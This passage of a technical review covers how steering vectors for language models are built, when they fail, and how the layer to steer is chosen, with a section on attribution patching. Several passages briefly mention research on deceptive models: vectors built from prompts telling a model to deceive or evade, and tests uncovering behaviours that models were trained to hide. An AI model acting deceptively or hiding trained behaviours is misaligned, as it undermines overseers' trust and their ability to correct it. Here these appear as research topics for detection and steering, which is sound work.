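Even a precise vector can have the wrong effect on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure this systematically, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, which also reported the answer-letter effect described earlier. They tested 40 datasets, mostly questions that a language model had written to probe AI behaviour, on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most of the datasets had 1,000 questions, 400 of which were used to compute the vector. By Braun's measurements, that is more than enough to make noise a minor problem.

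To define steerability, they start from the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. They take the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer:

$$m = \operatorname{logit}(y^{+}) - \operatorname{logit}(y^{-})$$

They measure $m$ at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. If $m$ rises steadily from −3 to 3 over that range, the steerability is 2, and each unit of the coefficient multiplies the odds of the target answer by e², or about 7.4. A negative slope means the vector does the opposite of what the researcher intended.

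Within a dataset, the slopes for individual questions varied widely. In several datasets almost half were negative, though the average effect could still be positive. Some datasets had a single broad cluster of slopes. Others, including one about preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones, had two clusters, sometimes with one of them negative. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter marked the target answer, but this simple balancing didn't remove the answer-letter effect.

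Largely the same datasets were steerable in both models. The rank correlation between the models was 0.77 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation), or 0.59 when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model. That seems fair for the first correlation, which accounts for about 59% of the variation in the ranks, but the second accounts for only about a third.

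Within each model, datasets that were steerable with the original prompts also tended to be steerable with the added instructions (correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), though the vectors had less effect on average. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. This is a drawback, because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

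### Two measurements on the examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked in the training activations for signs that a vector would fail. They used 36 of the multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions with a coefficient of 1. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Braun's thesis extends this work.

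The seven prompt formats mentioned earlier differ in whether the text includes an answer letter, an instruction, or five worked examples. For the same behaviour, the cosine similarity between their vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, and was lowest between formats with an answer letter and formats without one. With the letter, the researchers read the activation just after an answer has appeared; without it, they read the activation as the model is about to choose an answer, which probably involves different computations. With every format, between 29% and 43% of questions moved the wrong way.

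The differences between datasets were much larger, and two measurements tracked them. Directional agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\Delta_i, v)$$

It is 1 if all the pairs point the same way, and near 0 if they are scattered.

Separation along the vector compares the two groups of activations after projecting them onto the line through their averages. The discriminability index $d'$ is the gap between the projected averages divided by the typical spread:

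$$d' = \frac{|m_{+} - m_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_{+}^{2} + \sigma_{-}^{2})}}$$

where $m_{+}$ and $m_{-}$ are the projected averages and $\sigma_{+}$ and $\sigma_{-}$ the standard deviations. Suppose the averages lie at 1 and −1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, then $d'$ is 4, and for bell-shaped distributions a boundary at 0 puts about 2% of the examples on the wrong side. If both are 2, then $d'$ is 1 and the boundary misplaces 31%.

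Across the 36 datasets, both measurements had statistically significant rank correlations with the average size of the steering effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. But with 36 datasets, a rank correlation of only about 0.33 is significant at the usual 5% level, and a predictor that weak would be of little use for any single behaviour. The difference between the extremes is more informative. The length ratios of 2 and 4 mentioned above correspond to a directional agreement of roughly 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable.

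Agreement between pairs predicts effect size partly because it affects the length of the averaged vector. When pairs disagree, their differences cancel, so the vector is short. Braun and colleagues added each vector at its natural length, and a short vector gives a weak push whatever its direction. But length can't be the whole explanation, because agreement also predicts the share of questions that move the wrong way, and whether a small push helps or hurts a given question depends on the vector's direction, not its length.

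Directional agreement can also be misleadingly high for two reasons. First, each pair contributes to the vector it is compared with, so even random differences have an average cosine of about 1/√n with their own mean. This is a negligible 0.06 with 250 pairs, but 0.32 with 10, which could be mistaken for a real signal. Comparing each pair with a vector built from the other pairs avoids this. Second, shared text raises agreement, as it did in the formats with instructions, without making the vector more effective. The measurement is therefore better for comparing behaviours within one format than for comparing ways of writing the examples.

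### A study in which separation predicted nothing

Bas and Novak tested a similar idea on open-ended replies and got a very different result. Across 50 behaviours, they found no significant correlation between the separation of positive and negative examples and how strongly the steered replies showed the target trait, as scored by GPT-4.1. The correlation was −0.045, and the rank correlation was −0.122.

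The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Bas and Novak measured separation as a raw difference, without dividing it by the spread. As in the example above, two behaviours can each have a raw gap of 2 between averages while $d'$ is 4 for one and 1 for the other. Bas and Novak also describe their measure in two ways, once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in how strongly the examples show the trait. The second would measure how well the texts display the behaviour, not how the model represents it.

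But this can't be the whole explanation. The distance between the two averages in activation space is the length of the steering vector, and in Braun's data the easily steered behaviours had longer vectors. The choice of coefficient may matter more. Braun and colleagues kept it at 1, so longer vectors automatically had a larger effect. Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20, so a larger coefficient could compensate for a shorter vector.

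The studies also measured different outcomes. Braun and colleagues measured how much steering changed the model's answer, whereas Bas and Novak scored the steered reply. A model that is agreeable without steering will score high on agreeableness even if the vector does nothing, so such scores could hide any link between separation and the change due to steering.

Bas and Novak conclude that practitioners can't use easily computed vector statistics to choose coefficients in advance. Their data support this for raw separation, but they didn't calculate directional agreement or $d'$, and Braun and colleagues tested only multiple-choice answers. Whether either measure predicts success in open-ended text is therefore unknown. For now, a low value is a reason to examine the examples, but the steered replies still need testing even when the value is high.

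### Are the examples at fault, or the behaviour?

If steering fails even though more examples barely change the vector, the examples may contain a bias, or the behaviour may have no single direction that works for every input. Braun describes an ideal intervention as a function that turns any activation encoding the unwanted behaviour into one encoding the wanted behaviour. A steering vector adds the same offset to every activation, so no single vector can be right for all inputs if they need different changes.

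For example, suppose a behaviour corresponds to a change of +1 along some direction for 70% of questions and −1 for the other 30%. The average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the vector points in the positive direction and moves 30% of the questions the wrong way. With a million pairs, the estimate of 0.4 would be more precise, but the vector would still move those 30% the wrong way. Datasets with two clusters of slopes, like those Tan and colleagues found, would look much like this.

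A similar problem arose in Stolfo and colleagues' experiments with an instruction to end the reply with a particular sentence, which differs from request to request. Steering was less effective for this instruction, even though the examples were accurate and plentiful. Averaging over many such requests may capture the idea of a closing sentence, but it can't supply the specific sentence each request calls for.

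Tan and colleagues point out that any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region, so a vector that works on prompts like its training examples shows only that the behaviour is linear locally. For the vector to work on very different prompts, the same direction must have the same effect across a much larger part of the activation space. The weaker effects under changed prompts suggest that it does so only partly.

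Braun's thesis argues that when steering fails, the behaviour is usually the cause. Its main evidence is that the seven formats tended to fail on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs. It concludes that if better prompts don't help, better training data can't solve the problem, and that behaviours that are hard to steer need a more flexible intervention than a fixed vector.

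The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because all seven formats used the same underlying questions and answers. If a dataset's questions are ambiguous, or mix two behaviours under one label, every format has the same problem. The cross-model correlations are limited in the same way, since Tan and colleagues gave both models the same questions. In their shorter paper, Braun and colleagues are more cautious and acknowledge that the chosen training data may have failed to bring out a consistent direction. Tan and colleagues also list small or poor datasets as a possible cause, along with behaviours that the model represents non-linearly or as several separate behaviours.

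The wording of the examples apparently affects which questions succeed, even if it hardly changes how many do. Two formats that did equally well on a dataset often succeeded on different questions, and results for the format with five worked examples were negatively correlated with those for many of the others. If the model's representation of each question alone determined success, the same questions should fail in every format.

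Braun trained two kinds of linear classifier on 500 positive and 500 negative activations per dataset. On one hard-to-steer dataset, one of the classifiers separated the two groups completely, although they overlapped along the steering vector. This doesn't show that the model represents the behaviour linearly in a direction that the difference of means misses, because in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. To show that, the classifier would have to separate examples it hadn't seen.

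Some behaviours may be hard to steer because they require knowledge, not just a change of tendency. On Bas and Novak's 100-point scale, steering slightly outperformed a simple prompt for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but did much worse for impersonating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change how a model speaks but can't supply facts about a person such as Marie Curie. This is plausible, though they steered at a single layer, and a different layer or more varied example prompts might narrow the gap.

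A second, independently written set of questions about the same behaviour would help separate these explanations. If its vector worked on both sets of questions, the original examples were at fault. If both vectors had stopped changing as examples were added, and both failed on the same kinds of input, it would be more likely that the behaviour has no single direction. Tan et al. and Braun et al. had only one set of questions for each behaviour, so their results can't distinguish a badly represented behaviour from a badly written dataset. Writing a second set by hand doubles the work, which is one reason to ask whether a model could generate it.

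## Can the hand-picked examples be replaced?

Hand-picked examples can mostly be replaced. A language model can write contrastive pairs from a short description of the behaviour, and some newer methods need no pairs. People still write the description, choose the model that writes the texts and set the criteria a judge uses to accept them. Mistakes in any of these can affect the vector, just as mistakes in hand-picked examples do. In the comparisons published so far, scores also depend heavily on how a method turns the examples into an intervention, regardless of who or what wrote them.

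### Pairs written by a language model

Many recent studies follow a procedure from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes and reuses. A researcher describes a trait, such as sycophancy, to a language model. That model writes five system prompts that encourage the trait, five that discourage it, and 40 questions likely to bring it out, 20 for building the vector and 20 for testing it. The target model, the one to be steered, answers each of the first 20 questions ten times under each system prompt, giving 1,000 replies from encouraging prompts and 1,000 from discouraging ones.

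An LLM judge then scores every reply from 0 to 1 for the trait and for coherence. The procedure discards replies that score below 0.5 for coherence, replies from encouraging prompts that score below 0.5 for the trait, and replies from discouraging prompts that score above 0.5 for the trait. Without this filter, a refusal to play an evil character would count as an example of evil. The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations of the remaining encouraged and discouraged replies, usually with each reply's activations averaged over all its tokens.

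The filter makes the vector purer but can't remove a confound. In the earlier worked example, every positive text showed the concept. If only 60% of the positive replies and 10% of the negative ones do, the concept component falls from 1 to 0.5 while the topic component stays at 1.2, so the vector's cosine with the concept drops from 0.64 to 0.38. A perfect filter for the concept can only restore it to 0.64, because the judge doesn't check the topic.

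Generated prompts can introduce their own confounds. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the procedure to models that only continue text. One of the pairs it prints describes a character called Alex. The evil version has 54 words in three sentences, including "a carefully calculated move on a chessboard", while the good version is one plain sentence of 16 words. A model that continues these texts will probably match their style, so the resulting vector may capture melodramatic writing as well as evil.

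Changing the generator may not help with this. *PERSONA* (2026) had several language models write the prompts and used each set to build vectors for Llama 3 8B. It reports that the vectors remained effective on a personality test whichever model wrote the prompts, including compact open models, so an expensive generator isn't necessary. But if language models all tend to describe villains melodramatically, every set will contain that exaggeration, and a personality test probably won't penalise it. Using two generators is an inexpensive way to approximate the independent second set of examples that Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues lacked, though sets written by two people would probably differ more.

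The judge's criteria are also human choices. The usual cut-off is the midpoint of the scale, as in *Persona Matters* (2026), so a barely sycophantic reply counts as much as an extreme one. *Neural Transparency* (2025) had Claude Haiku 3.5 write the prompts and used a judge from a different company to avoid bias from Haiku grading its own work. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extended the procedure to 240 traits and kept only those with at least ten prompt pairs whose scores differed by 50 points or more out of 100. This filter is sensible quality control, but it removes traits that the model won't display on request, and those may be the ones people most want to steer.

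### The same generated data, used differently

Heyman and Vandeputte tested vectors from this procedure on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They adjusted the steering strength until the steered text was as coherent as the replies to an ordinary prompt for the trait. Averaged over the models, the difference-of-means vectors scored about 31 out of 100 for expressing the trait, and the prompt scored 86.

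The examples weren't the main obstacle, because other methods did far better with the same data. To find out what a prompt does inside the model, Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same reply through it with and without the encouraging prompt and subtracted the activations at each token. The prompt changed some tokens strongly and hardly touched others, whereas a steering vector normally changes every token by the same amount. Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), therefore lets the strength depend on the token's own activation:

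$$h'_t = h_t + a\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h_t + b)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, $a$ is the overall coefficient, and $w$ and $b$ determine how strongly each token is steered. Gradient descent fits $z$, $w$ and $b$ so that the steered activations match the prompted ones.

A fixed vector trained to match the prompted activations, still added at one layer, scored 52. Varying the strength by token raised this to 67, and also steering all layers raised it to 91, slightly above the prompt. Fixed strengths at all layers scored 90, so the number of layers mattered more than the variation between tokens. Training also copies the prompt's unwanted effects. If the sycophancy prompt makes replies longer, the trained method will tend to do the same.

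### Replies under two nearly identical prompts

The persona procedure already has the target model write both sets of replies, which avoids a difference in authorship. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also closely matches its opposite prompts. In its honesty data, the system prompt assigns the model a role and describes a specific failure from an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. A user affected by the failure then asks about it. The two versions of the prompt differ only in their last instruction, which tells the model either to admit the failure or to evade the question. This leaves much less room for accidental differences than the two descriptions of Alex.

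Fifty scenarios per trait were enough to build a working vector. The researchers used logistic regression, a classifier trained to separate the two sets of replies, to find the vector's direction, which closely matched the difference of means at every layer. Steering raised honesty to roughly 62 to 77 out of 100, depending on the steering method, in Llama 3.3 70B with a system prompt that told it to deceive. Coherence was 87 to 89. Compassion reached 71 to 78 in the parallel experiment. The honesty vector also raised scores on a separate honesty benchmark and doubled the rate at which tests uncovered behaviours that other models had been trained to hide. Self-written replies can therefore produce a vector that works beyond its training scenarios, though we can't tell from these results whether hand-written replies would have done better.

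Someone still has to invent the roles and failures and decide what honesty requires. Each scenario lists what an honest reply must disclose, so leaving any of it out counts as dishonest. This standard is reasonable, but a different one would change the scores. The method also needs a target model that obeys the malicious prompt, because it can't collect examples of cruelty from a model that refuses to be cruel.

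### One example and gradient descent

A difference of means from one pair is mostly noise; in the earlier example its cosine with the true direction was only 0.15. Gradient descent can get more out of a single example because it uses the model's own computation. It starts with an arbitrary vector $v$, adds it to the activations, calculates how a small change in each number would affect the probability of a chosen reply, and adjusts the vector accordingly. Repeating this maximises

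$$\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\; h + v)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is token $t$ of the reply. A change that has no effect on the reply's probability gets no push, so much of the noise in a one-pair average never enters the vector.

Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) optimised steering vectors from single examples. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* reports that the vectors they built from one misaligned example generalised broadly. This is surprising because one reply can't determine the several thousand numbers in a vector, and the vector could have fitted only that reply's particular words. The result makes the method attractive for behaviours with few examples, but the researcher still has to choose the exact reply, and there are no other examples to average out its peculiarities.

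Training a vector this way doesn't guarantee a good one, even with more data. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained a vector with this objective on 72 replies per concept for *AxBench*, the first large comparison of steering methods. On Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, it scored 0.024 out of 2. Heyman and Vandeputte later trained a fixed vector with much the same objective on the same benchmark and layer, and it scored 0.633. Details such as how the vector is scaled can apparently decide whether the approach works at all.

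### Sparse autoencoders and AxBench

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction, which can serve as a steering vector. Training needs no labelled examples, so nobody has to write contrastive pairs. The features still have to be interpreted afterwards, and a language model usually writes their labels.

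AxBench took 500 concepts from such labels. For each one, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive examples, which were replies that included the concept, and the Gemma model being steered wrote 72 ordinary replies as negative examples. Each example cost under $0.00006, so the data for all 500 concepts would have cost less than about $4.50. But because different models wrote the positive and negative examples, the data contain the authorship confound described earlier.

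Averaged over two models and two layers in each, prompting scored 0.894, the difference of means 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. Xenos and colleagues later tested models with no steering on 50 AxBench concepts and measured about 0.16, so the features may have had almost no effect.

The examples contained the information needed to recognise the concepts. When Wu and colleagues used the same vectors to detect concepts, the difference of means scored 0.942, as good as any method, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports Zou and colleagues' warning that a direction that detects a concept may not control it. Similarly, using labelled examples to choose sparse autoencoder features raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

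Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the features' failure. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by replacing the model-written labels with tags that people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched each feature to the tags of the posts on which it was active and kept the 50 best matches per site. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, had scored in AxBench. Steering with the features still did worse than prompting.

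Part of this gain probably comes from easier concepts. Scores for prompting also rose with the new labels, and a well-matched tag such as "baseball" is simpler than many of AxBench's descriptions. Other human work has replaced the hand-picking. Thousands of people tagged the posts, and Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the matching by repeatedly inspecting the results.

Optimisation may matter more than sparse features. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered replies towards levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning tasks. For the level "understand", contrastive activation addition scored 0.752, optimising ordinary activations scored 0.907, and optimising sparse features scored 0.950. Optimising ordinary activations was therefore enough to achieve about four-fifths of the improvement.

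### Scores since AxBench

Later methods have closed most of the gap to prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte compiled the scores below from their own tests and earlier work. The scores are for Gemma 2 9B at layer 20.

| Method | Needed for each concept | Score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature | A labelled feature | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | 144 examples | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 144 examples | 0.630 |
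| RePS, a vector trained on preferences between replies | Training examples | 0.892 |
| Fixed vector trained to imitate a prompt | 72 prompts and replies | 0.903 |
| Prompting | A prompt written by a language model | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | A description | 1.091 |
| PSR at all layers | 72 prompts and replies | 1.120 |

The scores of the difference of means and the vector trained to imitate a prompt differ almost threefold, although both methods add one fixed vector at one layer and use replies from the same benchmark. This result doesn't hold for every model. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, a fixed vector trained to imitate the prompt's activations scored only 0.311, while one trained on the probability of the replies scored 0.504.

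HyperSteer comes closest to doing without examples. It is a network that reads a description of a concept and produces the steering vector directly. It scored 1.091 on concepts like those it trained on and 0.934 on a separate set of new concepts. Its training still required many replies written by a language model, so that model's tendencies could affect every vector it produces.

### DIAL: learning from the model's own response to an instruction

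*DIAL* (2026) also removes the need for written replies. It trains on instructions, such as "Keep it short", and requests they apply to. The training signal comes from the target model itself, whose weights stay frozen.

At each token, the model calculates two probability distributions for the next token, $P_0$ from the request alone and $P_1$ from the request with the instruction. DIAL combines them into a "teacher" distribution:

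$$P_\alpha \propto P_0^{\,1-\alpha}\, P_1^{\,\alpha}$$

When the adherence level $\alpha$ is 1, the teacher behaves exactly like the prompted model. Lower values weaken the instruction's effect and higher values exaggerate it. Suppose that at some point in a reply, the model would stop with probability 0.2 without the instruction and 0.6 with it. If we treat continuing as a single alternative, the teacher stops with probability 0.38 at an adherence level of 0.5, and 0.9 at a level of 2.

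The "student" is the same model, without the instruction in its prompt but with a small trained adapter at one layer. The adapter reads the instruction and the adherence level and produces a direction $u$ and a threshold $\tau$ for each token. It then moves any activation that falls short of the threshold:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \tau - u\cdot h)\,u$$

A further learned step adjusts the length of the result. During training, the student generates a reply, and gradient descent changes the adapter to bring the student's distribution at every token closer to the teacher's. Training repeats each pair of instruction and request at 24 random adherence levels between 0.5 and 2. Because the adapter takes the instruction as text, it can steer towards new instructions without further training.

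On Gemma 2 9B, DIAL scored 1.036 on AxBench-style concepts held out from training, prompting scored 1.060, and combining the two scored 1.218. DIAL needed an adherence level of 2, which exaggerates the prompt's effect, to reach 1.036. At level 1, where it is meant to reproduce prompting, it scored 0.765, over a quarter below prompting itself. On instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, a version trained on 98,625 varied instructions followed 53.8% of test prompts at best, compared with 72.8% for prompting alone and about 77% for the combination.

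DIAL needs no contrastive pairs and no judge during training, but people still made several important choices. The researchers wrote the templates for instructing the teacher how to express a concept. One requires the concept in every sentence, and another is modelled on AxBench's own prompt, which probably helps on a benchmark that rewards clear use of the concept. They also capped the adherence level at 2 because the teacher's text deteriorated above that. The adapter also inherits the model's interpretation of each instruction. If the model becomes curt when asked to be brief, DIAL will learn curtness along with brevity, and a high adherence level may exaggerate both.

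### What would a fair comparison hold constant?

Most of these studies change the examples and the steering method together. A test of whether generated examples can replace hand-picked ones would build vectors from both for the same behaviours, using the same number of examples, the same formula and the same layer, and would try the same number of steering strengths for each. AxBench picks the best of 14 strengths for each concept, using five test instructions to choose and five to score, whereas DIAL uses one adherence level for all concepts.

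Test conditions can affect scores more than the choice of method does. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared LoRA with a "shift adapter" on AxBench's 500 concepts, using Gemma 2 2B. LoRA scored 0.914 and the shift adapter 0.867, a difference of 0.047. The original AxBench result for LoRA on this model was about 0.64. The later study used replies of 64 tokens instead of 128, different test instructions and its own training settings, which together raised LoRA's score by nearly six times the difference between the two methods. Scores from different papers, including those in the table above, are therefore only loosely comparable.

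Steered text should also meet the same minimum quality for every method, but AxBench sets no minimum. When Xenos and colleagues added one, the ranking of methods on their 50 concepts didn't change. However, they had to restrict the comparison to concepts for which every method's text met the minimum, and when the minimum was strict enough, no concepts were left.

The judge should be independent of the model that wrote the examples. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini both writes the positive examples and scores the steered replies, so a vector that captures GPT-4o-mini's style could score higher for that alone. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) defends the judge on the grounds that it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but the judge could still give higher scores to text in its own style.

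Finally, the comparison should use a layer that suits both sets of vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte mostly took their single layers from *Persona Vectors*, where those layers had worked best for difference-of-means vectors. That should have favoured the difference of means, so its low score is more convincing. If the scores were closer, using a layer chosen in earlier work for one method could determine which method scored higher.

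## How is the layer found, and why does tracing it by hand not scale?

Researchers usually choose the layer for a steering vector by testing many layers. Some instead trace the model's computation to see which layers and tokens carry information about the behaviour. Tracing takes little compute with a gradient-based shortcut, but people still have to write the test prompts, choose what to measure and interpret the results for every behaviour and every model. Tracing may also point to the wrong layer, because a layer that carries information about a behaviour isn't necessarily a good place to change that behaviour.

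### Copying one activation at a time

Activation patching copies an activation from a run of the model on one prompt into a run on another, and measures how the output changes. Nanda illustrates this in *Attribution Patching* with GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. The source prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the target prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the model should answer "John".

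The researcher runs the model on the source prompt and stores its activations. She then runs it on the target prompt, but overwrites the residual stream at one layer and one token position with the stored activation. The later layers compute their outputs from the patched stream. She measures the logit difference, which is the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for "John". Suppose it is 3 for the source prompt and −3 for the target prompt. If a patch raises the target's value to 2.4, it has closed 5.4 of the 6-point gap, or 90%.

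Repeating this for every layer and position produces a heat map. In Nanda's example, the early layers hold the decisive information at the second mention of a name. Around layers 7 and 8 it moves to the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

The direction of patching affects what the result means. Patching the source activation into the target run tests whether that activation is enough to produce the source answer, while patching the other way tests how much the model's answer gets worse without it. Nanda considers the first test much stronger evidence. It is also closer to steering, which tries to produce a behaviour by changing the activations at a chosen site.

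### The gradient shortcut

Each patch requires its own forward pass, meaning one run of the model over the text. Attribution patching estimates all the patches together. Let $f(h)$ be the logit difference as a function of one activation in the target run. For a small change, a function is approximately a straight line, so

$$f(h_{\text{source}}) - f(h_{\text{target}}) \approx (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})\cdot\nabla f(h_{\text{target}})$$

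The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how much the logit difference would change for a small increase in each number in the activation. If the target activation is (1, 2) and the source activation is (3, 1), the difference is (2, −1). With a gradient of (0.5, −1), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.

A single backward pass, the computation that training uses to find gradients, gives the gradient for every activation in the run, so the researcher needs two forward passes to record the activations and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy used this estimate to find circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a task, and reported in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that it did better than all existing automated methods.

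### Where the estimate fails

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention, where a model already gives almost all its attention to one token. A small change then makes hardly any difference, so the gradient is close to zero, but a large change can still redirect the attention. For example, suppose the attention weight follows a sigmoid curve and the patch lowers the underlying score from 6 to −1. The weight falls by 0.73, from 0.998 to 0.269, but the gradient at 6 gives an estimated drop of only 0.017.

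The other is cancellation, where a component raises the logit difference directly but lowers it through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. Overestimating the indirect effect by 5% makes it −0.9975, so the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues correct the first problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps that follow. For the second, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and average the sizes of the estimates. They then patch the highest-ranked components exactly, which removes false positives. Patching random groups of the remaining components gives a statistical limit on how much they could have missed.

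A few components may cause most of the error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of it in tests on GPT-2. Measuring those four exactly would remove most of the error, provided the researcher can identify them.

Nanda found the estimate decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer), but bad for large ones such as the residual stream. The formula assumes a small, local change, but replacing the residual stream affects everything in the later layers. Steering vectors are usually added to the residual stream, so the estimate is least reliable where researchers most want to use it.

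### What does tracing cost?

Exact patching takes one forward pass for each layer and token position. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes per pair.

| Prompts | Exact patching | Attribution patching |
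|---|---|---|
| One pair, 32 layers, 50 tokens | 1,600 passes | About 4 |
| 28 such pairs | 44,800 passes | About 112 |
| One pair, 80 layers, 6,000 tokens | 480,000 passes | About 4 |

If a pass over a short prompt takes a twentieth of a second, 44,800 passes take about 37 minutes, which is manageable. If a pass over 6,000 tokens in a large model takes two seconds, 480,000 passes take 11 days. The shortcut is therefore convenient for short prompts but almost necessary for long ones.

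The saving in compute matters even more for anyone tracing parts smaller than a layer. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold saving for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Nanda admits that such comparisons are somewhat unfair to exact patching, because a sensible researcher would patch large parts first and subdivide only the important ones.

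### The work left for people

The researcher has to write pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, normally with the same number of tokens so that the positions line up. The answers also have to differ at a single token, so that the researcher can compare two logits. This is easy when the answers are names, but sympathetic and cold replies might both begin with "I'm", "That" or "Oh". To trace sympathy, the researcher has to contrive a sentence in which the next word alone shows whether the reply is sympathetic.

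She also has to choose the metric. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, report that the technique has many variants and that there is little consensus on how to apply it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give practical advice on the pitfalls of choosing a metric. Even the simple example with John and Mary has a pitfall, because GPT-2 Small is biased towards "John" by about 1 logit, compared with a total logit difference of about 3. Nanda removes the bias by also running each pair with the roles of the prompts reversed and averaging the results.

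Reading the heat map takes judgement too. Before the first layer, the prompts differ only at the second name, and after the final layer, the answer depends only on the last token, so strong effects at those two points are inevitable. The map also can't show anything the two prompts share, such as how GPT-2 determines that the sentence calls for a name.

Suppose the prompts for one behaviour take two days to write and check, and each heat map takes half a day to interpret. Ten behaviours in four models would take 20 days of writing and checking prompts and 20 days of interpreting heat maps, however fast the computer is. A new model can also split words into tokens differently, which may mean rewriting some of the prompts.

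### Is the traced layer the best one to steer?

Research on editing model weights gave an early reason to doubt that tracing finds the best layer to change. Researchers had used a form of activation patching to locate facts in particular layers, then edited the weights there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that these locations were not a useful guide to the best layer to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing hadn't located the fact. That result concerns permanent changes to weights, so it doesn't settle the question for steering, but the logic of patching suggests that tracing may also miss the best layer to steer.

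If a researcher copies the source run's residual stream at every token position of one layer, the later layers receive exactly what they received in the source run. The model then gives the source answer whichever layer she chose, so this test can't show which layer is best. The heat map distinguishes between layers only because it is made by patching one position at a time, which shows where the information is at each depth.

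Steering usually adds the same vector at many positions and for every prompt, so its success at a given layer depends on whether one fixed change suits many prompts. Patching doesn't test this, because it copies an activation computed for one particular prompt.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports similar results, although the researchers measured how well a classifier could read each trait and did no patching. In the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, the activations for compassionate and dismissive replies barely overlapped from the early layers onwards. Those for honest and dishonest replies were furthest apart around layer 32 and stayed well separated in deep layers. But steering worked best at layer 29 for compassion and layer 26 for honesty, and poorly in the earliest and latest layers. A classifier may still be able to tell from a late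 layer whether a reply is honest, even when too little computation remains for steering to change it.

A direct test would be to trace a behaviour, steer at every layer with vectors from the same examples, and compare how the two methods rank the layers. The large sweeps by Panickssery and colleagues and in the honesty study included only the steering.

### Why one token can mislead about a whole reply

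Tracing usually measures the next token, but most people want to change a whole reply. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) illustrates how much the two can differ. Raj applied contrastive activation addition to seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, choosing the layers and coefficients with two-choice questions. An LLM judge then scored free replies from 0 to 4, using 24 prompts for each of three behaviours.

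For sycophancy, the settings carried over. The average score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For refusal, negative steering lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but positive steering also lowered it, to 2.51. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

The last two results could come from a poor layer, a poor coefficient or a vector that captures only the choice between two printed answers. Whichever it is, the two-option test didn't reveal the problem. It also can't detect a reply that never ends. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 12 of the 288 sets of three replies contained an unfinished reply, all from Llama 3.1 8B.

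### Layer sweeps

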